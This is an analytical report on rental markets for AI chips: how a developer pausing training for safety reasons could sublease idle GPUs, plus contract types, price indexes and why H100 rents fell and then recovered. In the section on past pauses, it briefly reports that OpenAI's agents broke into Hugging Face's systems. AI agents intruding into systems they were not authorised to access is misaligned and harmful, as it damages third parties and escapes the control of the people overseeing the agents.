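# Renting out idle AI chips: secondary markets, rental prices and what a pausing developer could recover

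## What computing capacity would a safety pause leave idle?

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, own almost none of the hardware they use. They rent hundreds of thousands of specialised chips from cloud companies, mostly on multi-year contracts that they must pay whether or not they use the chips. If either company began a safety pause, halting training because it had found a danger in its own models, it would still owe the rent. The cost of the pause would depend partly on what the company could do with the chips in the meantime. A promise to pause is more credible if the developer can recover most of its rent, because it then loses little money by pausing and has less reason to decide that the danger was not so serious.

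Anthropic's computing bills have grown fast. The company spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025, out of total spending of $9.7 billion, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI reprinted in Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent roughly $9.8 billion on computing and infrastructure, about as much as it had spent on everything in 2025. That estimate comes from dividing quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz (2026) took from press reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by 1.72, the research firm Sacra's ratio of revenue to computing and infrastructure expense. Mowshowitz, who went through the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

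### What the developers have promised

AI developers make promises about pausing in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, commits the company to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk of catastrophe and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Elsewhere Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider pausing". OpenAI's *Preparedness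 Framework* of April 2025 is stricter on paper. Once a model in development reaches a "Critical" level of capability, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes further development of a dangerous model depend on how well the company protects the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it). It requires safeguards on use only for outside release and, for some risks, high-risk internal use.

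Developers have loosened some of these commitments and may loosen others. Anthropic's earlier policy included a commitment to pause, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company rewrote it in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace. OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

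OpenAI has also paused in practice. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) treats the framework as a commitment to halt development at the Critical level. That summer, OpenAI had early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might reach that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's agents had also just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were a significant number of Astra workloads that did not yet meet a new security standard.

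Much of OpenAI's work continued, however, including smaller training runs and evaluations, and safety research was the first to move into the new secure environments. The new monitoring system also needed computing capacity equal to about 20 per cent of the inference (the running of models) that it monitored. OpenAI did not say how many chips stood idle, but a partial pause like this clearly frees much less capacity than the size of the research programme would suggest. The pause was also short. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described the safeguards for release.

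The next pause may involve several companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a staff meeting in September about the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone. A joint pause would put several large fleets of chips on the market at once and remove some of the companies most likely to rent them.

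### How developers rent chips

The chips are GPUs, also called accelerators, which do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's successive types include the H100, H200, B200 and B300. Amazon designs its own chips, called Trainium, and Google designs its own, called TPUs. Anthropic uses many of these chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Trainium plausibly made up over half of Anthropic's fleet in late 2025. Anyone renting those chips from Anthropic would need software that runs on them.

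Rents are quoted in dollars per GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. A month has about 730 hours, so renting one GPU for a month at a hypothetical $2 an hour would cost about $1,460. To compare fleets of mixed chips, Epoch AI converts each chip into the number of H100s with the same on-paper speed. By this measure, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A fleet of that size supplies about 1.27 billion H100-hours a month.

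AI developers rent chips mainly from hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out AI chips alongside other services. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, mainly rent out AI chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026 were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025 and added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026.

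Contracts run from an hour to five years, and the long ones are usually take-or-pay, meaning that the customer owes the rent whether or not it uses the chips. A developer that paused training would therefore usually keep paying for idle chips under its long contracts, while it could stop renting any chips it had hired by the hour. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts. Anthropic also has a good deal of short-term capacity. Sacra reports that the company blamed a fall in its margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of higher-cost short-term computing. In a pause, Anthropic could let those short-term rentals lapse but would still have its long contracts.

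### Training, experiments and serving customers

An AI developer uses its computing capacity for three broad purposes. Final training runs produce the models that the company releases. Experiments include testing new methods at small scale, generating synthetic training data, and training models that it never releases. Serving means running finished models for customers.

Final training runs account for a small part of developers' spending on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's research computing in 2024 at about $5 billion, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. They checked the pattern against two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed their research spending. To estimate the cost of the final runs, they divided the number of operations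 each model needed by the speed the chips actually reach, which they assumed to be 15 to 35 per cent of the maximum for the main phase of training. They then multiplied the resulting GPU-hours by a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. By this estimate, final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of research computing spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and drops to about 12 per cent if that model's family is excluded.

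The figure for serving has to come from a different estimate. Epoch AI uses a reported figure of $6.8 billion for all of OpenAI's cloud computing in 2024. Subtracting the $5 billion for research leaves about $1.8 billion for serving and anything else. Final runs therefore took roughly 7 per cent of the total, experiments and other research 66 per cent, and serving at most 26 per cent. Because the two estimates were made separately, these shares could easily be off by several points. Denain and Wu warn that experiments leave chips waiting between jobs more often than final runs do, so research accounts for less of the arithmetic than of the spending. Spending is still the right measure here, because rent is charged by the hour whether or not the chips are busy.

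The table applies these shares to OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, to give a sense of scale for three kinds of pause.

| Kind of pause | What stops | Share of computing (2024 split) | H100-hours freed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | A single final run | Under 7%, averaged over a year | Under 93 million |
| All frontier training | Final runs and the experiments that prepare them | Between 7% and 74% | 93 to 930 million |
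| All research | Everything except serving | Up to 74% | Up to 930 million |

A training run's share of a year's computing understates how many chips it occupies while it lasts. A run that uses 4 per cent of a year's computing but lasts three months occupies about 16 per cent of the fleet during that time, if the fleet stays the same size. Cancelling it would free a large block of chips for a short time. The range for a halt to all frontier training is very wide, because nobody outside the company knows how many of the experiments exist only to prepare the next big model, and a developer might well continue the others. A halt to all research would free the most, though less than the full 74 per cent if safety research, evaluation and monitoring carried on, as they did at OpenAI in August. Even so, the amount would be large relative to the market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI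 compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025, and 74 per cent of that is 7 to 11 per cent of the world's supply.

By late 2026 the research share was probably lower. Anthropic took in $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $6.8 billion on computing, so its revenue was about 0.66 times its computing bill. By the third quarter of 2026 the ratio was 1.72. Unless Anthropic started earning far more on each chip, more of its chips must now be serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI considers gross margins (the part of revenue left after the direct cost of serving) between 40 and 80 per cent. If the same range held in the third quarter of 2026, serving took anywhere from a third of the computing bill to all of it. That range is too wide to serve as an estimate, but it suggests treating 74 per cent as a ceiling on the research share,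 at least for Anthropic. A research pause puts a smaller part of a developer's rent at risk when the developer earns more from customers.

### Four ways out

The simplest thing a developer can do with freed chips is serve its own customers, which requires no outside party or new contract. OpenAI could have used chips this way in September 2026. Siddiqui reported that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra had left it short of capacity. Anthropic could have moved some work from its $5 billion of expensive short-term rentals onto freed chips it was already paying for. This option depends on customers wanting more of the existing models, and that demand may fade in a long pause if competitors keep releasing better ones. It also fails if the developer has to withdraw a model already on sale because that model is dangerous.

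A developer that subleases its contracted capacity to a third party still owes the provider the full rent, so it bears the loss if the subtenant pays less than that or stops paying. The developer gets the chips back when the sublease ends, which suits a pause it expects to be temporary. However, the tenants with the most use for a very large block of chips include rival developers. Renting to one of them would speed up a competitor, and Anthropic gives competitors' progress as its reason for not promising to stop alone.

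Under an assignment, the developer transfers the contract, including its debts, to a new customer. If the provider accepts the new customer and releases the developer, the developer no longer owes anything, but it also loses access to the chips. To resume training six months later, it would have to find new capacity at the rental price at that time.

The developer can also hand the capacity back to the provider by using an exit clause or negotiating a settlement. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's profile of Anthropic, describes a contract with SpaceX that either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Under a contract like that, a developer that paused would waste at most about three months' rent. Suppliers may differ in whether their long contracts allow an exit, a sublease or an assignment.

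A company that owns its chips can sell them for whatever the second-hand market offers. A tenant has only the right to use the chips for the rest of the contract and the duty to pay for them, so if rents have fallen below the contract price, the contract can be a net liability. OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of their capacity. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use capacity that their parent companies allocate to them, so if either paused, its parent would have to find another use for the chips. Google already rents some of its capacity to Anthropic.

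## Where is GPU time traded, and what does it cost now?

A developer that subleases its idle chips can rent them by the hour to many small customers or sign one contract with a single large tenant, and its income per GPU-hour depends heavily on which it chooses. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that early in 2026, customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for B200s that Amazon could take back at any time. *What does a B300 cost?* (computedesk, 2026) found that B200s averaged $3.82 an hour in privately negotiated deals that April.

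### Short, medium and long contracts

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys rental prices and arranges some rentals, divides the market into three segments by contract length. The shortest contracts run for less than three months. They include on-demand rentals, which a customer can start and stop at will, and spot rentals, which usually cost less because the provider can take the chips back. Both suit customers with brief or irregular jobs. Much of this capacity is left over from providers' longer contracts, though some companies, such as Runpod and Lambda, specialise in it.

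Providers of on-demand chips typically keep the same price for months while the number of chips in use rises and falls. They cut the price when too many chips stand idle and raise it when customers have rented them all. SemiAnalysis therefore considers the share of chips in use a better early sign of demand than the price. A seller that matches the going on-demand price may still lack tenants for some of its chips. If it charges $4 an hour and fills half its hours, it earns an average of $2 per available GPU-hour, less than it would get from one tenant paying $2.50 around the clock.

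Medium-length contracts run from three months to about three years. Smaller AI developers and companies with AI products mostly sign for one to three years. One-year contracts also attract customers outside the AI industry and large buyers who need more than their long contracts supply. Because this extra demand comes and goes, SemiAnalysis treats the one-year rent as the most sensitive sign that chips are getting scarce. In early 2026, the largest developers also used medium-length contracts to rent extra capacity and keep their older H100 and H200 clusters. A pause by one of them would therefore add chips to this segment and could also remove a buyer.

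The longest contracts run four or five years, usually five, and large AI developers sign most of them. One contract often covers a cluster that draws 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in racks of 72. The developer usually has a say in the cluster's design and often takes the servers as "bare metal", without the provider's software. The neocloud can borrow against the contract to buy the chips. Sometimes a hyperscaler provides a backstop by signing the contract with the neocloud and reselling the capacity to the developer. Lenders then rely on the hyperscaler's credit, and the hyperscaler keeps part of the revenue.

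A safety pause might last only weeks or months, so a pausing developer would probably have bought in the longest segment and be selling in a shorter one. This can help the developer, since providers generally charge more per hour for shorter commitments. However, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that price projections by the data company Silicon Data showed long contracts sometimes costing more than on-demand rentals, because some companies would pay extra to be sure of having chips later.

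### Why most prices are private

Most GPU rentals, measured by value, run for at least six months. The two sides negotiate the price privately and rarely publish it. In August 2026, the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), examined this market in a request for comments on possible futures contracts. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (2026), a law firm's summary of the request, the CFTC found that the market was fragmented and that prices were set mainly in opaque deals between two parties.

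Large customers have good reason to negotiate, because a difference of ten cents per GPU-hour on a cluster of 24,000 GPUs is worth about $21 million a year. Cahill's *The Basis of Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's review of the market, lists cluster size, region, the network connecting the chips, start date and level of service among the terms that the parties can tailor. These differences affect a cluster's value. For example, 1,000 H100s on a fast shared network can train one large model, but the same number scattered across several buildings is of little use for that.

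These differences do not seem to explain all the variation in price. In the deals that computedesk tracks, the B300 and the older B200 switched places as the more expensive chip four times during the B300's first two months of trading. computedesk argues that differences in contract length, region or reliability would explain the spread of prices in a well-functioning market, but that buyers and sellers in this one do not know what others have paid. The firm sells price data, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the CFTC's account is consistent with it. A developer selling in a hurry would be at a disadvantage in such a market, because a neocloud that signs contracts every week would have a better idea of what tenants were paying.

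### How a seller uses each channel

**Open marketplaces** such as Vast.ai, Runpod and Akash connect owners of chips with customers who want to rent a few, often only one. Sellers on Vast.ai install its software on their servers, list them and set a price. Customers choose from the listings or bid for capacity that the seller can interrupt. On Akash, a customer describes the job and states the most it will pay, and sellers bid for the work. Runpod rents out chips under its own name and gets some of those chips from outside data centres.

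The marketplace handles payment and keeps a share. If it keeps 20 per cent and a seller lists H100s at $3.92 an hour, the median posted rate in November 2026, the seller receives about $3.14 for each hour rented. If tenants fill 70 per cent of the hours, the seller's income averages about $2.20 across all hours. The seller also bears much of the cost of failures, because a broken server earns nothing until someone repairs it. Customers who rent interruptible capacity bear the cost of restarting their work when they lose that capacity.

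These marketplaces suit a seller with a few servers. Twenty thousand GPUs, at eight to a server, fill 2,500 servers. Renting them out in small pieces could require thousands of tenants, many of whom would leave within days. If the servers belong to a cloud provider, the developer might also lack the right or the technical access to install a marketplace's software on them, although a developer that rents bare metal does have the technical access.

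San Francisco Compute runs an exchange for blocks of time on groups of connected servers, with set start and end times. Sellers set a minimum price, buyers set a maximum, and the exchange matches them. Buyers who finish early can offer their remaining hours for resale. The exchange suits a customer that needs several hundred connected chips for a two-week training run, because a cluster of that size would be hard to assemble from separate listings on an open marketplace.

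The channel also suits a developer that does not know how long its pause will last. The developer can sell one week at a time and stop when it wants to resume training, though it earns nothing from unsold weeks. Failures are more serious than on an open marketplace, because one broken server can interrupt a job running across the whole block. Either the seller or the exchange has to keep spare servers ready, which earn no rent while idle.

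**Brokers.** A seller tells a broker the type and number of chips in its cluster, the location, the network, the dates available and the lowest price it will accept. The broker looks for tenants and introduces them to the seller, and the tenant and seller sign a contract directly. The broker normally takes a commission. SemiAnalysis does some of this work by helping AI developers find capacity at neoclouds.

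Some companies that call themselves exchanges work in much the same way. Compute Exchange matches buyers and sellers of future capacity, and according to Cahill the parties then negotiate and carry out the deal directly. Ornn, best known for its price index, also runs an exchange that matches supply and demand, its co-founder said in theCUBE's *Wayne Nelms, Ornn*.

Brokers can handle larger orders than most marketplace listings, and contracts that run for months or years. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s early in 2026, half the providers it asked were completely sold out. Because the broker is not a party to the rental, the contract has to settle who pays when chips fail. Cahill recommends that contracts for future capacity promise exclusive access that the tenant can verify, and set out the uptime, the remedies for outages and the seller's right to substitute other chips.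 A seller that promises "best efforts" offers its tenant much less and should expect a lower price.

**Direct wholesale deals.** The developer can also approach a large tenant directly. They first agree on the chips, dates and price. The tenant then tests the cluster and normally pays part of the rent in advance, and the developer hands over access. SemiAnalysis' contract prices are based on the tenant prepaying 25 per cent of any contract of three months or more. On a one-year rental of 1,000 H100s at $2.35 an hour, that is about $5.1 million out of $20.6 million. The prepayment partly protects the developer if the tenant stops paying.

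A direct deal avoids a marketplace's fee or a broker's commission, but it takes lawyers, engineers and time. If the cluster fails, the tenant will expect compensation from the developer, but only the provider can repair the servers. The developer should therefore promise its tenant no more uptime than the provider has promised it. Most large neoclouds want tenants to commit for at least a year, and a tenant big enough to take a whole cluster may also want a year's certainty. A developer that insists on the right to take the chips back at a month's notice will probably have to accept a lower rent.

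In early 2026, SemiAnalysis heard that customers were already subletting on a smaller scale by dividing up their clusters and renting out the parts. But only direct contracts have routinely covered tens of thousands of GPUs. A single 50-megawatt deal covers several hundred times as many chips as the 64-GPU order that SemiAnalysis had trouble filling. A developer could combine channels by renting most of its chips to one or two large tenants and selling time on the rest in short blocks.

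### How the price indexes work

Because so few rental prices are public, several companies publish indexes that estimate the going rate. Their methods differ, so a seller needs to know what each one measures.

SemiAnalysis bases its one-year H100 index on a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers. It publishes the 25th to 75th percentile range of prices, which was $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026, and checks it against completed deals, including some it has arranged. The index covers the kind of contract neoclouds prefer to sign, but it depends on participants reporting their prices honestly.

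The firm also publishes a composite index, updated every hour. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the firm collects prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and aggregators, takes at most one price per provider each hour, and calculates an average that gives hyperscalers more weight. It rejects implausible jumps and, if a provider's price is missing, reuses the last one for a limited time. For the H100, the firm also blends in results from its contract surveys, moving gradually from each survey to the next. Its B200 index has no survey data.

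Ornn's index uses only completed transactions, so it reflects prices that buyers paid rather than prices that sellers advertised. It covers the H100, H200 and B200, along with a consumer chip, the RTX 5090. But it can rest on very few deals when trading is thin, and it cannot include private deals that nobody reports to Ornn.

Silicon Data collects prices from neoclouds, hyperscalers, data centres that house other companies' servers, and private rental platforms, and adjusts them to a common contract length and scale. Its best-known series, the H100 and B200 indexes chosen for CME Group's planned futures contracts, are narrower. CME's *The new currency for the AI economy* says these indexes track hourly on-demand rents at neoclouds and leave out hyperscalers. This limits their use for pricing a one-year sublease of a large cluster.

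The newest entrant is Platts, the S&P Global service that assesses oil, gas and electricity prices. It launched 16 daily GPU price assessments on 1 December 2026, according to a Chinese-language report by 吳 (2026), *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*. They cover four chips (the H100, H200, B200 and B300) in both on-demand and interruptible form, with each price quoted per GPU-hour and per million tokens of model output. Neither Ornn nor Silicon Data covered the B300 in August. It is still unclear whether cloud companies and traders will adopt Platts' prices as a standard.

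No index was generally accepted by July, when CF Benchmarks (2026) published the rules for its own H100 neocloud index. It gave the lack of a widely established reference price as a reason for creating the index.

### Why the indexes disagree

Reported rents for the same chip can differ widely. In early December 2026, reported B200 rents ranged from $6.62 to $8.92 an hour, so the highest was 35 per cent above the lowest. A single seller's prices can vary even more. On 28 November, the rental platform Spheron (2026) was charging $11.06 an hour for a B200 on demand and $5.25 for one on spot. Spheron's prices can change within a day as availability changes, so an index's reading can also depend on the hour at which it samples them.

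EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, 22 per cent below that week's median advertised on-demand rate of $3.53. The median was based on 36 listings from 34 providers. Timing can explain little of the gap, because the transaction index had moved by only 1.8 per cent over the previous week.

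EconoTimes warns against treating the gap as a discount, since the two figures come from different sets of rentals. The transaction index also gives more weight to larger rentals, whereas a median of listings gives a small provider about as much influence as a large one. Suppose one provider rents out 9,000 GPUs at $2.50 and two others rent out 500 each at $4. The median provider charges $4, but the average GPU earns $2.65. The average is more useful to a large seller because it reflects where most of the chips went.

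Large customers do seem to get discounts, however. In April 2026, computedesk compared its private deals with the rates that neoclouds listed for the same chips. B200s averaged $3.82 in private deals, 27 per cent below the listed average of $5.24. B300s averaged $4.03, 22 per cent below the listed $5.20. These comparisons have some of the same weaknesses, since the privately traded chips may have come from cheaper providers, but the gaps are similar in size to the one for the H100 in October.

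The choice of providers can affect a price index as much as the choice between posted and transaction prices. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracked posted rates at 75 providers and found that on-demand H200s in early November ranged from $2.09 an hour at Beam, a small cloud company, to $13.78 at Microsoft. Some of that difference comes from different server configurations, but an index that gives hyperscalers extra weight will still tend to be higher than one restricted to neoclouds.

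Some posted prices are for chips that nobody can rent. Sarı could confirm availability for only 10 per cent of B300, 15 per cent of B200 and 30 per cent of H100 listings, though the status of many others was unknown. SemiAnalysis marked on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. When chips are that scarce, customers may be willing to pay well above a posted rate that has not changed, so posted prices are not always too high.

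Indexes also react at different speeds. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the middle of SemiAnalysis' one-year contract range for H100s rose 38 per cent, from $1.70 to $2.35, while its H100 composite slipped from $2.84 to $2.80. The composite probably missed much of the rise because it draws on posted prices, which providers seldom change, and blends in survey results gradually. A developer that relied on the composite that winter would have thought the market was flat, and could have signed a one-year sublease for much less than its chips were worth.

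A large seller can also move the index it is watching. The CFTC has asked how an index could guard against a provider that changes its posted rate, or steers capacity towards or away from the venues the index samples. The CFTC was worried about deliberate manipulation, but a pausing developer could have the same effect without meaning to. The index might fall sharply if the developer offered 20,000 GPUs through those venues, but might not move at all if it rented the same GPUs to one tenant in a private deal.

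Even a perfect index would give only an average price. Cahill compares it to the price of electricity at a regional trading hub, which can differ from the price at any one power station. Similarly, a cluster with a slow network or an inconvenient location will rent for less than the index, and a well-connected one may rent for more.

### Rents by kind of price

The table gives US dollars per GPU-hour. A dash means that the source has no comparable figure for that chip.

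| Kind of price | Date | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted on-demand, median of many providers | Early November 2026 | $3.92 | $4.61 | $7.99 | $9.32 | Sarı |
| Posted on-demand, one platform | 28 November 2026 | $2.65 | – | $11.06 | – | Spheron |
| Posted spot, one platform | 28 November 2026 | $2.20 | – | $5.25 | – | Spheron |
| Posted reserved, median, mixed contract lengths | 2 November 2026 | $3.26 | – | – | $5.02 | Sarı |
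| Completed neocloud rentals | 16 October 2026 | $2.74 | – | – | – | EconoTimes |
| Privately negotiated deals, average, mixed contract lengths | April 2026 | – | – | $3.82 | $4.03 | computedesk |
| One-year contracts, middle half of survey | April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | – | – | – | SemiAnalysis |

The last two rows, one-year contracts for H100s and privately negotiated deals for B200s and B300s, are the most relevant to a seller of tens of thousands of GPUs, because it would have to sell in much the same way. Those figures date from April 2026, and rents rose afterwards before starting to slip in November, so a seller in December would need newer ones.

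For the H100, the $2.74 from completed rentals in October is a reasonable starting point. Estimates for the newer chips are less certain. If private deals were still as far below posted rates in November as they had been in April, B200s would have rented for about $5.80 and B300s for about $7.20. The B300 estimate looks high next to Sarı's median of $5.02 for reserved chips, the posted rate for customers who commit to a set period. That median doesn't prove the estimate is too high, because it combines several contract lengths and comes from a different group of providers than the on-demand median, but a cautious seller would plan on the lower figure. For 20,000 B300s rented around the clock, budgeting at the posted on-demand median of $9.32 instead of $5.02 would raise projected revenue by about $63 million a month.

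## Why did H100 rents fall in 2024 and 2025, and why did they recover?

One-year contract rents for H100s fell from about $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.40 in April 2026. These figures are the midpoints of the price ranges in SemiAnalysis' contract survey. Short-term rents fell much further than contract rents, and posted prices often moved late.

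### From shortage to surplus

Nvidia's H100 reached customers in March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and startups competed for chips to train their own models. Eugene Cheah recalls in his October 2024 essay *$2 H100s* that rents began at about $4.70 an hour and climbed above $8. Cheah co-founded Featherless.AI, which runs downloadable models for customers, so he followed the market as a buyer.

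The $8 was probably what customers paid to get chips quickly. One-year contracts cost less than half as much in the first half of 2023, at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour. However, Cheah also reports that some customers signed three- to five-year contracts at more than $4 an hour, typically paying half or all of the rent in advance, to get to the front of the queue. Longer contracts usually cost less per hour, so these prices are hard to reconcile with the survey. The survey range leaves out the most expensive quarter of contracts, which may have included these.

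The table shows SemiAnalysis' H100 figures in dollars per GPU-hour. A dash means that there is no figure.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | – | $2.50–3.10 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | $4.44 | $3.45 | $2.15–2.45 |
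| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| July 2025 | $2.79 | $2.25–3.00 | $1.70–2.00 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

By August 2024, according to Cheah, customers could win small blocks of H100 time, lasting days or weeks, at auction for $1 to $2 an hour. That quarter, H100s cost $3.45 an hour on demand and about $2.30 on one-year contracts. The widely repeated fall from $8 to $2 therefore compares the price of an urgent purchase in 2023 with the price of leftover capacity in 2024. One-year contract prices fell by about a third between early 2023 and the end of 2024, which is still a large loss for anyone who had committed for longer.

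Amazon made its big cut after most of the fall had happened, when the composite index had already halved. From 1 June 2025 it reduced on-demand rents by 44 per cent for H100s, 25 per cent for H200s and 33 per cent for the older A100s, according to *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025), a notice from its cloud business, AWS.

Amazon's price before the cut was also very high. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a price survey updated in October 2026, found Amazon charging $6.88 for an on-demand H100. If that rate had not changed since the cut, Amazon had previously charged about $12.29. Even the lower rate was more than twice what SemiAnalysis recorded for on-demand H100s in mid-2025. The cut may explain part of the composite's drop from $3.34 to $2.79 that summer, because the index gives hyperscalers extra weight. The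 midpoint for one-year contracts fell only from $1.95 to $1.85 over the same period, and reached its low of $1.70 in October.

### What pushed rents down

The simplest explanation for the fall is that many of the chips ordered during the 2023 shortage, when customers waited six months or more for H100s, came online in 2024. Meanwhile, some of the largest developers, including Meta and xAI, were building their own clusters and needed less rented capacity. The timing fits, since one-year rents had their steepest quarterly fall in the second quarter of 2024, from a midpoint of $2.80 to $2.35. But new supply lowers rents only if it grows faster than demand, and rents rose in 2026 even though cloud companies kept adding chips.

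Cheah puts more weight on customers who resold capacity they had reserved. Many startups had signed long contracts in 2023 to train their own models. Some finished training and no longer needed the cluster, while others changed their plans before the chips arrived. They offered the unused time through companies such as Runpod, Together AI, Vast.ai and San Francisco Compute, usually from clusters of 64 to 512 GPUs. Since they had already paid, or would owe the rent regardless, they preferred renting out the cluster at a low price to leaving it idle.

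A cloud company loses money on a rental that doesn't cover its electricity and staff. But a tenant that owes the full rent anyway gains from subleasing at almost any price above the cost of arranging it, so a group of such tenants can push rents below what it costs to provide the chips. A developer that paused would be in the same position as these tenants.

Cheah's evidence for the size of the effect is thin. He cites the offers he was receiving, the auction prices and his own estimate that fewer than 50 teams in the world wanted clusters of 128 or more H100s to train models, while more than 50 such clusters existed. That comparison doesn't establish a surplus, because one large developer could use several clusters. He also doesn't estimate what share of the capacity on offer came from resellers. His account best fits the low auction prices of August 2024, because the auctions sold the kind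 of short, irregular blocks that resellers were offering. It probably explains less of the fall in one-year rents, although cheap short rentals must have given some customers a reason to refuse a year's commitment.

Cheah also argues that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, reduced demand for medium-sized clusters. Once Meta's Llama 3 and similar models were good enough, many companies gave up on training from scratch and adapted an existing model instead. Adapting a model typically took four servers or fewer, compared with 16 or more to train even a fairly small one. Investors also stopped funding most new companies that planned to train their own models.

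But open-weight models also gave more companies a reason to rent chips, to run the models. Cheah expected this demand to grow, and SemiAnalysis later named the rapid adoption of open-weight models as one of the first causes of the recovery. So these models probably lowered rents in 2024 and raised them from late 2025. *H100 prices are melting UP*, a follow-up in AINews, the newsletter that published Cheah's essay, places the bottom of the market after the shock of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025. Rents on one-year contracts show little sign of that shock. They ranged from $1.80 to $2.10 in both the first and second quarters of 2025 and reached their low months later.

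The midpoint for one-year H100 contracts had already fallen by $1.10 of the eventual $1.35 when Amazon began offering the newer B200 in May 2025. Customers may have held out for lower prices before then because they knew better chips were coming. B200s were also cheap for a while. Tunguz (2026), an analysis of Ornn's transaction index, found that the B200 rented for only 28 cents an hour more than the H200 in November 2025, when a large new supply reached the market. A customer who could get a much faster chip for a little more money had less reason to rent an H100, so newer chips may well account for the last 25 cents of the fall.

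The neoclouds also undercut one another. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) described H100 price cuts alongside a wave of new neoclouds. SemiAnalysis recalls that before late 2025, these companies cared most about keeping their chips busy before the next generation arrived, and several would compete for each customer. This competition explains how a surplus lowered prices, but it could not have created the surplus.

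The hyperscalers competed less fiercely. GIXtools' *AWS cuts prices of some EC2 Nvidia GPU-accelerated instances* interprets Amazon's cut as a move against Microsoft and Google. AWS attributed the cut to savings from its own growth and, in the same notice, described GPUs as scarce. Microsoft did not cut its list prices in response. IntuitionLabs found that the two Microsoft H100 rates it checked dated from December 2023 and March 2024, so they did not change during the slump and recovery.

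On this evidence, late deliveries and a drop in the number of companies training their own models caused most of the fall in rents in 2024. Resale and competition then determined how far short-term rents fell.

### How Cheah's forecast turned out

Cheah advised against buying new H100s. He put the cost of buying and installing one at $50,000 or more, not counting electricity and cooling, and assumed it would last five years. If rents halved gradually over that time, an owner would need a starting rent of more than $2.85 an hour to beat the stock market, and would lose money below $1.65. Both figures assume the chip is always rented. He considered a halving over five years generous, because he saw rents falling by at least 40 per cent a year, especially for small clusters.

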